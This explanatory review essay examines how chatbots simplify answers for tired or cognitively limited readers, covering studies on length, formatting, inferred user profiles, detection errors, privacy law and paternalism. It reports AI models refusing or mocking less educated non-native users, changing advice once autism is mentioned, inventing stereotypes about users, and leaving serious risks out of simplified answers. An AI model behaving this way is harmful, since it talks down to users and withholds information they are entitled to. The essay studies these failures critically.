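The original sentence scores just above a fifth-grade target. Deleting the exception brings the grade well below the target, but putting the exception in its own sentence lowers it even further. In this case, the text can be made easier to read without making it less safe.

A user can ask for both simple language and complete content. Stephan and colleagues told ChatGPT to write for a reading age of 11 or 12, keep all the clinically relevant information and invent nothing. Their checks found no losses, but they didn't test what would happen without those instructions. Thakur's results show that a careful prompt doesn't always work, so it is still worth asking the chatbot afterwards to list every condition and exception in the original and check that each one is in the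 rewrite.

### The case for rewriting anyway

Some disability organisations oppose using AI for accessible writing. Rodgers, in *AI Can Create Plain-Language and Easy-Read Versions of Every Written Material*, thinks rejecting it would waste a great opportunity. She is Microsoft's director of disability policy and recommends its Copilot, so she has an interest, but her main argument doesn't depend on the product. Good plain-language writing takes time, training, money and testing with readers, and nobody will do all that for every school notice, court form and workplace policy. The realistic alternative to an AI version of most documents is therefore the original, not an expert's version.

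Rodgers also points out that a printed document can't respond when a reader gets stuck. Someone reading a guide to benefits can ask a chatbot what "means-tested" means, then ask for an example and how the rule affects their own payments. They can do this in private and at their own pace. This could help people who are embarrassed to ask a person, though the readers in Buell's trial rarely asked questions when they had the chance.

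These arguments are strong when the reader can't use the original. A person who can't follow a seven-page letter may be better off with a rewrite that gets the deadline right and loses some nuance. But that person is the least able to notice if the deadline is wrong. Rodgers accepts that AI can be inaccurate and calls human review "nonnegotiable", especially for rights, benefits and legal matters.

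Human review, however, brings back much of the work that AI was supposed to remove. Carrer and colleagues found that editors who corrected AI drafts were about 30% more productive than those who simplified texts from scratch, finishing about 13 documents in the time that ten used to take. That gain would help an overworked charity, but it is far too small to make simplifying every document feasible.

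Review can also miss things. Rodgers used AI to make an Easy Read version of her own article. The article calls review "nonnegotiable", but the Easy Read version says people "should" do it. The Easy Read version also describes a European law on product instructions as a law about information in general. It warns about bias but not about inaccuracy, and it doesn't mention the organizations that oppose using AI in this way. People who read only that version get a more favorable picture of AI than readers of the full article.

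When review time is limited, it makes sense to start with documents where leaving out a condition could harm someone's health or make them lose money or their home. For everything else, the rewrite can appear next to the original. Patients in research cited by Alabed and colleagues said they wanted both versions together. Many readers who need the rewrite won't be able to compare the two, but a relative, nurse or support worker could.

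## Which answers give people trouble in conversation?

The trials so far gave people a text and then tested how well they understood it. Nobody tests people after an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, but some users show they had trouble by repeating their request or saying the answer confused them. Wang and colleagues looked for both signs in more than 84,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini from July to October 2025. About half the conversations were about money and half about health. The users lived in the United States and had agreed to share their chat histories for payment.

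### How the study detected trouble

To find repeated requests, a program reduced each message to its main words and compared it with every earlier message from the same person in that conversation. The similarity score was the largest of three numbers:

- how closely the letters of the two messages match, from 0 to 1
- shared words / all the different words in the two messages
- 0.85 × shared words / words in the shorter message

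A message that scored at least 0.72 counted as a repetition. Suppose someone asks "Can I put hot soup in the fridge?", gets the padded answer, and then asks "Is hot soup safe to put in the fridge?" The questions share four main words (put, hot, soup, fridge), and the second adds "safe". The second number is therefore 4/5, or 0.80, and the third is 0.85, so the program counts a repetition. It would also count "Can I put hot soup in the freezer?", which is a new question, because its letters match the first question's at about 0.82. People may also repeat a request because the answer was wrong, or because they want another draft of a letter.

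For the other sign, the team trained a small language model to recognise messages such as "I don't get your answer". It scored 0.97 out of 1 on test messages using F1, a measure of accuracy, but the labelled data included examples that GPT-5.5 had invented, and real messages may be harder to classify. The team treated questions like "what does this term mean" as trouble with the subject, not with the answer. That probably misses some trouble with dense answers, since a person may ask what "escrow" means only because the chatbot used the word without explaining it.

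The team then measured five features of the chatbot's answers:

| Feature | Measure |
|---|---|
| Length | Average number of words per answer |
| Readability | Flesch Reading Ease |
| Formatting | List items, headings, bold phrases and certain emojis per 30 words |
| Variety of vocabulary | Average number of words before different words fall below 72% of the total, counting afresh each time |
| Information density | Nouns, verbs and adjectives divided by all other words |

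By a hand count, the information density is about 0.8 for the plain soup answer and 1.9 for the dense one, so this measure detects the missing small words that Flesch Reading Ease rewards. When a conversation contained a sign of trouble, the team measured only the part before it, so the chatbot's attempts to fix the problem wouldn't affect the results.

### What the user was trying to do

The user's goal was more clearly linked to trouble than most features of the answer were. The study reports these links as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 2.13 means that the odds are 2.13 times as high. If 10% of other conversations contained a repeated request, that ratio would raise the share to 19%.

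| User's goal | Money: repeated request | Money: confusion | Health: repeated request | Health: confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Learning about a subject | 1.80 | 2.57 | 0.99* | 1.31 |
| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.28 | 1.71 | 1.22* |
| Analysing personal data | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 2.01 |
| Comparing options | 1.36 | 1.81 | 1.44 | 0.90* |
| Solving a problem | 1.05* | 2.12 | 1.11* | 1.28 |
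| Creating something | 1.60 | 1.65 | 1.68 | 1.06* |

Each figure compares conversations that had the goal with conversations that didn't, after adjusting for the other things the team measured. An asterisk marks a figure that was not statistically significant.

People who wanted a single fact had the least trouble. People learning about money were the most likely to be confused, although they weren't asking the chatbot to decide anything for them. They had to connect several unfamiliar ideas, which strains working memory.

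The odds of confusion were 1.86 times as high in health conversations that mentioned mental, behavioural or neurodevelopmental conditions as in those that mentioned no disease. Some of these users may have had the conditions themselves, but others may have been parents, partners or students. The study has no data on users' disabilities.

### Why length had no fixed effect

Longer answers went with slightly fewer repeated requests. The odds ratio was 0.997 in both subjects, which the study's tables round to 1.00. That ratio is for a single additional word, and the effects multiply, so the ratio for 100 additional words is 0.997 raised to the 100th power, or about 0.74. If 10% of conversations contained a repeated request, 100 more words per answer would go with a rate of about 7.6%. Length also had a statistically significant link with confusion in the health conversations, but the tables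 again round the odds ratio to 1.00, so they don't show whether longer answers went with more confusion or less.

The effect of length also depended on how varied the answer's vocabulary was. Among short answers, those with a more varied vocabulary were followed by fewer repeated requests. This advantage shrank as answers grew longer in both the money and health conversations, and in the money conversations it disappeared at around 600 words. One possible reason is that a short answer with varied words makes several useful points, while a long one introduces more terms than a reader can keep track of.

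Confusion in conversations about money followed a similar pattern. Longer answers were associated with less confusion when information density was low and more when it was high. The two trends crossed at about 150 to 200 words. Wang and colleagues warn against treating either crossing point as a general limit, and the link between density, length and confusion did not appear in the health conversations. Among texts that scored as easy to read, longer ones were also associated with more confusion, which is further evidence that short words and sentences don't guarantee understanding.

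Wang and colleagues suggest thinking of readers as having a "conversational complexity budget", so that they can cope with one kind of difficulty if the others are small. This is a reasonable way to describe the results, but the researchers didn't measure any reader's budget.

These are patterns in existing conversations, so they can't show that a feature of an answer caused the trouble. A complicated question may lead to both a long answer and confusion. The analysis also doesn't adjust for the number of messages in a conversation, and people who send more messages have more chances to repeat a request. If brief answers lead people to send more messages, repeated requests will be more common after brief answers even when nobody is confused. The same problem affects the figures for users' goals, since research and learning probably take more messages than looking up a fact.

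A more serious gap for exhausted readers is that the study can't detect when someone gives up without saying so. If long answers drive them away, the study will count their conversations as successes, and long answers will look better than they are. All three researchers work at Stripe Partners, a research consultancy, and independent teams would need to repeat the analysis on other conversations.

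### Do long answers make people want to stop?

An experiment can ask people directly whether they want to give up. For *Textual Cues, Cognitive Load, and Social Fatigue* (2026), Wu, Peng and colleagues gave 142 people in China a faulty digital recorder and had them report the problem to an after-sales chatbot. The team randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the chatbot, all of which led to the same outcome:

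| | More information | Less information |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2,004 words, 7.3 bits | 1,822 words, 6.8 bits |
| Short | 1,212 words, 7.1 bits | 493 words, 6.1 bits |

The number of bits is higher when the text has more different nouns and verbs and uses them more evenly. Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as "I would stop using conversational AI if I could". The long versions raised the wish to stop by 1.20 points (95% interval 0.77 to 1.63), and the versions with more information raised it by 0.53 points (0.06 to 1.00).

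The evidence that length has an effect is fairly convincing, but the evidence for information is weaker because the short version with more information was also 719 words longer than the other short version. Wu and colleagues conclude that long dialogues increase mental effort, which causes fatigue, which makes people want to stop. This is plausible, but participants rated all three in the same questionnaire, and one of the four statements about effort was that the chatbot had been ineffective, which people may have agreed with because they were annoyed rather than because the conversation took effort.

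All the participants were students or had a university education, and 83% were under 30. If long dialogues tired them, people with less spare capacity would probably tire sooner, though the experiment didn't test this. The experiment also compared whole dialogues, and the shortest was 12 times as long as the plain soup answer. It therefore can't show whether 150 words is too many for one reply.

### Long explanations make people more confident

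Even a reader who finishes a long answer may trust it too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of AI explanations in an experiment with 179 people. Each person saw answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Long explanations typically ran 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind of about nine words gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

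People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, they would rate the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between 54% and 57% could easily be chance.

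People were much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am sure". They were better at judging which answers were right when Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right. The models are old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), but the result concerns how people react to explanations, and newer models can still give long explanations for wrong answers.

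Some explanation may still help people catch mistakes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems with answers from GPT-5. The researchers had changed the conclusions of seven answers so that they no longer fitted the reasoning. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the team grouped them as short, medium or long. The estimated chance of catching a faulty answer was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. People accepted correct answers between 71% and 81% of the time across the three groups.

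The peak at medium length is weak evidence for an ideal length. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 13% to 42% for short answers, 36% to 71% for medium ones and 17% to 49% for long ones. Only seven faulty answers were split among the three groups, so one unusually obvious contradiction could have produced the peak. Friedman and colleagues also didn't write the same answer at different lengths. There is stronger evidence that people often accepted a conclusion that contradicted the answer's own reasoning, even though the researchers had asked them to check it.

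### Do headings, bullets and bold text help?

In Wang and colleagues' conversations, formatting was linked to more trouble on one measure and less on another. Each additional formatted element per 30 words was associated with higher odds of a repeated request (odds ratio 1.10 for money and 1.12 for health). It was also associated with lower odds of confusion in the health conversations (0.78), but had no clear link with confusion in the money conversations. Chatbots may use more formatting when a question is complicated, which could explain some of the repeated requests.

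There seems to be no published experiment that changes only the headings, bullets or bold text in a chatbot's answers and tests what readers understand. The closest is a study in *HoT* (2025), which had AI models highlight the facts from a question that each step of an answer relied on. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with or without the highlights, and had up to two minutes for each.

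| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 55% | 72% |

Highlights cut the time people took by a quarter, which could matter a lot to someone who tires quickly, but they also made people more likely to accept wrong answers. On these figures, highlights would improve people's overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time. Even then, the few wrong answers could do serious harm if they concern medicines. The 75% is only a rough guide, because the gain on right answers was small compared with the differences between students.

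Research on other texts also suggests that formatting can help readers. In one experiment for *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024), people found plain text harder than text with visual aids, and they were most confident in their answers when the text had highlights. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent*, a review, cites a study in which people understood consent information better as text with line spacing, bold type and bullets than as a flowchart. But a result from consent forms may not apply to chatbot answers with half their phrases in bold.

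Expert ratings can't show which answers give people trouble either. In *LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers*, raters found ChatGPT's answers easier to understand than Gemini's, which the researchers attribute to ChatGPT's headings and short paragraphs. But the rating scale gives points for such formatting, so a well-formatted answer would score higher even if caregivers understood it no better.

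### When a shorter answer helps

The case for brevity is strongest when someone wants a fact and the extra words are about something else. Removing them saves effort and takes away nothing that the person asked for. The case is weakest when someone is learning, because the extra words may be the explanation. Suppose a person who has never had insurance asks how a deductible works. A chatbot could reply in 10 words:

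> Covered losses above your deductible are reimbursable, subject to limits.

Or it could use 30:

> A deductible is the part of a bill you pay yourself. If yours is $500 and a covered repair costs $800, you pay $500 and the insurer pays $300.

The longer answer leaves a newcomer much less to work out. Three more paragraphs on how to choose an insurer would instead introduce new ideas before the newcomer has absorbed the first one. Someone who already knows what a deductible is and only wants to check the amount needs just "$500".

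*ReLay* (2026) gives some reason to think that a shorter text can work for newcomers if they can ask questions about it. Fifty people understood AI summaries they could discuss with a chatbot better than fixed summaries by human writers, even though the AI summaries were shorter (285 words on average, against 398). The AI summaries were also personalised, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effects of conversation and personalisation.

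A shorter answer should also state any real doubt. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, about nine words were enough to tell people that the model wasn't sure, so cutting the warning would save very little reading.

The hardest case is a person who is new to a subject and exhausted, who needs the explanation but can't take it in all at once. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing complete answers with explanations that arrive one step at a time. Researchers running such a trial would need to record who stops before the last step.

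## What happens when a model guesses what a user can handle?

An expert and an exhausted beginner can type exactly the same question. To give them different answers, a chatbot needs some information about who is asking. It can get this from several signals, listed here from the one users consent to most clearly to the one they consent to least:

| Signal | What it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
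| A request, such as "two sentences, please" | What the person wants from this answer | They can't know what a shorter answer would leave out. |
| A saved setting | How they usually want answers | Their needs may have changed, or someone else may be using the account. |
| A disclosed condition | A difficulty they think is relevant | People with the same condition differ, and the user may be asking for someone else. |
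| Signs of trouble, such as a repeated question | That an answer probably didn't work | The answer may have been too long, too dense or simply wrong. |
| Spelling and style | How the person writes | Good readers also make typing errors, have dyslexia or write in a second language. |

A user who makes a request or saves a setting is choosing how the chatbot should answer. Someone who mentions a condition may want the chatbot to take it into account, but hasn't chosen how. A system that judges users by their spelling, or records when they seemed confused, creates an inferred profile, which is a guess about their abilities made from data they did not offer for that purpose.

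### What models do with a diagnosis

*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) tests how GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 respond when told that a user is neurodivergent. Its benchmark, NDBench, consists of 576 answers from the two models to 24 questions. Some questions asked for help with planning or for a technical explanation, and others asked how to act more "normal". Along with the question, the models received either no information about the user, a profile of a user with ADHD, autism, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD, or a profile and instructions. The instructions told the models to use headings and lists, break tasks into steps, acknowledge the user's experience, and never advise the user to hide their traits.

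| | No background | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in length (tokens) | – | +39 | +84 |
| Change in number of headings | – | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Urging users to act "normal", GPT-5 (0 to 4) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Urging users to act "normal", Claude (0 to 4) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

With the profile and instructions, the answers were about 22% longer. The extra 84 tokens are roughly 63 words, more than the entire plain soup answer. Some users may need a task broken into steps, which takes more words, but a person who tires quickly could find the adapted answer harder to finish than the original.

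A profile by itself hardly changed how often the models urged users to act "normal". They gave that advice less often only when the instructions forbade it, so a developer can't assume a model will work out from a diagnosis what would be harmful.

The profile did make the answers sound more certain. Words such as "maybe" and "might" fell from about two per answer to fewer than one for every two answers, with or without the instructions. Removing them makes a text more direct, but some may have expressed real doubt.

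Two AI judges also looked for infantilising language, but their agreement was no better than chance. Gupta and Buryi suggest that such language was rare in these answers, since the scores were close to zero, but the scores are too unreliable to show this. The researchers also invented the profiles and didn't ask any neurodivergent people to read the answers, so we don't know whether the adapted answers were more useful.

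Mentioning a diagnosis can also change the advice a model gives. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six models to questions such as whether to join colleagues for drinks. When the user mentioned being autistic, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining social invitations 74.4% of the time, compared with 15.5% when the user didn't. Across the six models, mentioning autism made a recommendation to decline about 2.4 times as likely.

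The 11 autistic people Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about these changes. One appreciated the caution because she didn't want a chatbot to push her into burnout, while others found it infantilising. Several liked that answers to autistic users were more specific, and one also wanted them to be more concise. A person who mentions autism to get clearer wording may therefore also get different advice about whether to go out, without asking for it.

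Describing a student as disabled can lead a model to give a simpler explanation, even without further detail. Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, had four models explain mathematics and science problems to invented students. Some profiles described the student as disabled but didn't name the disability or give any evidence of ability. On one set of problems, GPT-4o mini's explanations for American students averaged a grade level of 10.57 for those described as disabled and 11.33 for the others. Most of the models showed this pattern, but GPT-OSS-20B reversed it on some problems.

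That difference is small, but the effects of several labels can add up. In one example, Qwen 2.5 explained a circuit problem at Grade 18.7 to a high-income student at an elite Indian college, and at Grade 8.4 to a disabled, low-income student from a rural area. Both explanations were limited to 512 tokens, and the simpler one used all of them on basic concepts and never reached the later steps of the solution.

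### Less educated users and non-native speakers

The best-known evidence that models can treat some users worse comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B two sets of multiple-choice questions: 817 about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and 1,000 from science exams (SciQ). They put a short self-introduction from the user before each question. One user was a neuroscientist from Boston, and another was an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English was imperfect. The less educated users were Jimmy, who fixed cars in small-town Texas, and Alexei, who fished and fixed cars in a Russian village and wrote in broken English.

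On the questions about misconceptions, all three models did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when there was no description. The results on the science questions were more mixed. These are the percentages of correct answers from a further test, in which the researchers wrote pairs of descriptions that differed only in education:

| | No description | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
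|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user, far more than for the more educated Iranian or the less educated American. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama did almost as badly for the more educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so any personal description seems to have lowered its accuracy.

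Part of Claude's fall in accuracy may come from refusals, which the researchers didn't count as correct answers. Across both sets of questions, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.8% from more educated non-native speakers and 3.6% when there was no description of the user. The other two models refused less educated non-native speakers no more often than users with no description.

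Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, but in less than 1% of those to highly educated users. If the 43.7% figure holds for less educated non-native speakers, about 5% of their questions received such a refusal. Claude told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it answered the same question correctly for others.

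The descriptions probably exaggerated the effect. Few people introduce themselves with their hobbies before asking about biology, and the researchers acknowledge that the descriptions were caricatures. Some of Claude's replies were in the first person, as if the model lived in a village and knew nothing about investing. Claude may have treated the description as a role to play rather than as information about the user. That would still be a failure, but it would not be caused by a low estimate of what the user could handle.

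These models are now several generations old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the full test on the leading models of 2026. Related studies have mixed results. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that models answered every ordinary question about careers whatever the user's identity, although their tone varied. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two small open models from 2025 and found that stating a racial identity could increase refusals, while writing in a dialect almost eliminated them.

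The most recent evidence about non-native speakers links requests written in better English to better answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a model to translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying quality, then gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open models. The translations varied in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. For most of these qualities, answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of five for each additional point on a four-point scale. By comparison, models ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

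The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but requests with weaker organisation or vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weakness. These answers don't necessarily reflect a lower estimate of the user, because a poor translation may also be vaguer and so harder to fulfil. Another AI model scored the answers' quality, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's. Still, Zhou and colleagues show that a user's style can affect the answer even if the developer never built a system to detect it.

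### Guesses that go beyond the evidence

Newer models also make up a lot about their users. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then asked for personal texts such as a dating profile or a description of the person's flat. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about a person were stereotypes or had no basis in the facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 35.1%, and GPT-5.5 had a rate of 38.5%.

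Some of these tasks can hardly be done without inventing details, since nobody can describe a flat from three facts about its owner. The rate was 59% on the most imaginative task but still 27% on the most concrete one. None of the tasks involved judging how much someone could read, but a model that fills gaps this readily might also guess at a user's cognitive capacity. For example, it might assume that a user who mentions a stroke has trouble with language, when many people who have had a stroke do not.

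Models are likely to guess worst about people who don't fit a stereotype. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether leading models could work out users' preferences from earlier conversations. They were right 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a common stereotype, but 33.0% when it went against one. A model could therefore misjudge a dyslexic lawyer who wants every detail of a ruling more often than one who wants a summary.

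The models did even worse, at 17.5%, when they had to tell the user's own preferences from someone else's. Carers often ask questions for other people. A daughter who asks how to explain a hospital letter to her mother, who has dementia, might then get simplified answers to her own questions about work.

An irrelevant user profile can also make answers worse. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that adding a profile changed the performance of 11 of 15 models on tests of emotional understanding, nearly always for the worse. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), irrelevant personal touches came mainly from a stored profile and hardly at all from memories of earlier conversations.

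Little is known yet about how such guesses affect users. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed users of personalised models over time, but it instructed the models not to speculate about them. It describes the effect of inferred traits as an important research gap.

### A system built to adapt

One way to avoid guessing is to give the system the user's level. The Cognitive-Level Alignment Framework, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) present in *Cognitive-Level Adaptive Generation via Capability-Aware Retrieval and Style Adaptation*, writes for a basic, intermediate or advanced reader in three steps:

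1. It looks up the topic in a map of linked concepts, each labelled with a level. A basic reader gets only basic concepts, while an advanced reader gets concepts from all three levels.
2. It writes in a style suited to the level. The team used direct preference optimization to train this style on about 520 questions, each with an answer for every level.
3. As it writes, it adjusts the model's internal weights to favour words connected with the concepts it found.

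The evaluation relied mostly on readability formulas and on OpenAI's o1 model, which judged whether each answer matched its intended level. Llama 3.1 8B's answers matched 89% of the time with the framework, but only 49% of the time with a few examples in its instructions instead, because it then wrote intermediate answers for nearly everyone. GPT-4o reached 89% with just the examples, so a stronger model may not need the framework.

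In a small evaluation, three education specialists rated the answers, and three primary school pupils and three graduate students chose the ones they preferred. The pupils chose the framework's answer 53% of the time, GPT-4o's 32% of the time, and a third model's the rest of the time. Nobody tested whether they understood what they read, and the published descriptions of these readers don't mention a disability.

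The levels also correspond to stages of education, which are a poor measure of cognitive capacity. An exhausted physicist may need advanced concepts in very few words. An adult with aphasia may know a subject well but need simple grammar, and might not like the basic style, which used the phrase "sky dancers" in an example about buoyancy. Limiting basic readers to basic concepts could also withhold important information. If the map labelled an interaction between two medicines as advanced, a basic reader would never be told about it.

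### When most of the flags are wrong

If nobody tells the system a user's level, it has to detect who needs a simpler answer. Balyan, Crossley and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Using natural language processing and machine learning to classify health literacy*, using secure messages that patients had written.

An illustrative example shows why even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 10% of users need simpler answers, and that a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. For 1,000 users, the results would be:

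| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs simpler answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Doesn't need them | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 people flagged, 90 (53%) don't need simpler answers. The detector classifies most people in both groups correctly, but the group that doesn't need simpler answers is so much larger that even a small error rate there produces more false flags than correct ones.

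The share of wrong flags therefore depends on how common the need is. A national survey cited in *A Dataset and Resources for Identifying Patient Health Literacy Information* found that 36% of US adults had basic or lower health literacy. If that many users needed simpler answers, only 18% of the same detector's flags would be wrong, compared with 86% for a need that affected 2% of users.

Whether the detector is worth using also depends on what each kind of error costs. Let M be the cost of missing someone who needs a simpler answer, and F the cost of simplifying for someone who doesn't. For the 1,000 users in the example:

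| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answers for everyone | 100M |
| Simpler answers for those flagged | 20M + 90F |
| Simpler answers for everyone | 900F |

The detector does the least harm overall when missing someone (M) is between about 1.1 and 40 times as harmful as simplifying unnecessarily (F). Within that range, it can be worth using even though most of its flags are wrong.

If the simpler answer keeps every fact and condition, F is small, because an expert loses a little time and may feel slightly insulted. If it leaves out a warning, F could be larger than M. A reader can see that an answer is too long and ask for a shorter one, but can't see what a shorter answer left out. However, an exhausted person may be unable to ask again. If a chatbot gave the ordinary answer and offered a simpler one, a wrongly flagged reader would lose only the time it takes to read the offer.

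The detector's errors probably wouldn't fall on people at random, although the calculation treats them as if they did. Suppose that 150 of the 900 users who don't need simpler answers write in a second language. If the detector wrongly flags 40% of them and 4% of the other 750, it still makes 90 wrong flags, for an overall error rate of 10%, but two-thirds of those flags fall on the second-language writers. Since their style stays much the same from day to day, the detector would also flag many of the same people repeatedly.

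### Why stored profiles go stale

A profile that was accurate when a system stored it can be wrong a few hours later. Suppose a woman with an illness that causes fatigue can manage full answers 70% of the time and only short ones the other 30%. A fixed profile that calls for full answers will be wrong 30% of the time, compared with 70% for one that calls for short answers. Collecting more data won't get the error below 30% unless the system also records what her capacity depends on, such as the time of day.

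If a user asks for shorter answers on her worst days and makes no requests on other days, the system's only evidence about length comes from the days when she could manage least. It could then conclude that she always needs short answers. What the system has learned about a user can also go out of date more slowly, as the person recovers from a brain injury, learns a subject or develops dementia.

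Models may not correct such mistakes by themselves. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had the 12 models update a record of a user over eight rounds of conversation. Nine added new guesses at a steady rate, typically five to 15 per round. The five that added guesses fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of their earlier ones, while two others replaced most of theirs. The researchers used only two invented users and told the models to preserve what they had recorded, so a memory system with improved instructions might do much better.

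Users can correct a profile they can see, but that takes effort. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that people in a minority have to do more of this work, and give up more privacy, before a system suits them. For someone with severe fatigue, checking the system's guesses could take more energy than reading a long answer.

### What the law says about inferring a disability

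The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about health, including disability. A company may process such data only if one of a limited set of exceptions applies. For an ordinary chatbot, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent.

EU restrictions on processing sensitive data, such as health information, apply even when the user hasn't stated a condition. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they also cover sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other data, and in a 2023 case about Meta it ruled that they apply whether or not the information is correct. A company that infers from someone's spelling that they have dyslexia therefore probably needs their explicit consent, even if the inference is wrong. It is less clear whether consent is needed when a chatbot simply replies in plainer words to a misspelled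 message and stores nothing about the user.

A saved setting may also reveal a disability. Many people would choose short sentences, but someone who always asks for Easy Read may well have an intellectual disability. The GDPR requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, which is a reason to store "use short sentences" instead of "has dyslexia". The first note reveals less about the person and is a clearer instruction for the chatbot.

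Low literacy and weak English aren't health conditions, so guesses about them don't normally get the GDPR's special protection for health data, but its general rules still apply. A company must have a lawful reason for processing personal data, tell people what it does with the data, and let them see and correct it. It must also keep the data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, which would be difficult with a fixed profile of someone whose capacity changes from hour to hour.

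Britain has similar legislation, but its regulator takes a somewhat narrower view of inferences. Under its guidance, an educated guess about someone's health gets the special protection only if an organisation uses it to treat that person differently. Giving someone a simpler answer because of a suspected disability would probably count as different treatment.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, so it usually doesn't cover what people tell an ordinary chatbot. California's broader privacy law counts inferences about a person's intelligence, abilities and aptitudes as personal information, and lets residents ask the companies it covers to show them those inferences.

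## When does simplifying become paternalism or manipulation?

Even a correct guess that a user is exhausted doesn't settle what a chatbot may leave out of its answer. Suppose a woman has a fungal infection in a toenail, and her doctor has offered her tablets for it. After a night shift she asks a chatbot about them and gets this reply:

> The tablets clear the infection for about seven people in ten. You take one a day for three months, and some people get an upset stomach. There is also a nail paint, but it works for far fewer people.

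Every sentence is true in this invented case, but the chatbot has left out a rare and serious risk:

> In rare cases, the tablets cause serious liver damage. If your skin turns yellow or your urine turns dark, stop taking them and call a doctor.

Some people wouldn't risk their liver at all to treat a toenail, and would choose the paint if they knew the tablets could harm it. Someone who chooses the tablets without knowing the warning signs could keep taking them while her liver fails.

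### Is the omission paternalism?

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls an act or omission paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person hasn't consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will benefit that person. Dworkin considers withholding information to be clearly interference if the person has a right to it.

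Patients often have a right to be told about risks. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a doctor who hadn't warned a pregnant woman with diabetes of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The doctor thought that most women, if told, would ask for a caesarean, which she believed wasn't in their interests. The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant. The ruling is about doctors, but a patient who relies on a chatbot needs the same facts.

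Whether the omission is paternalistic also depends on the reason for it. If a developer told the chatbot to spare tired users any alarming details, purely for their own good, the missing warning fits Dworkin's definition. If a length penalty in training made warnings rarer, the woman is in just as much danger, but the fault is carelessness, because nobody left the warning out for her benefit. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a slightly broader definition, which includes acting with indifference to what the person values. That would cover a chatbot designed to protect tired users without considering what any of them cares about.

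Philosophers disagree about when paternalism is justified. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and we can't warn him because we don't share a language. Under soft paternalism, we may stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, we must let him. Under hard paternalism, we may sometimes stop him even then.

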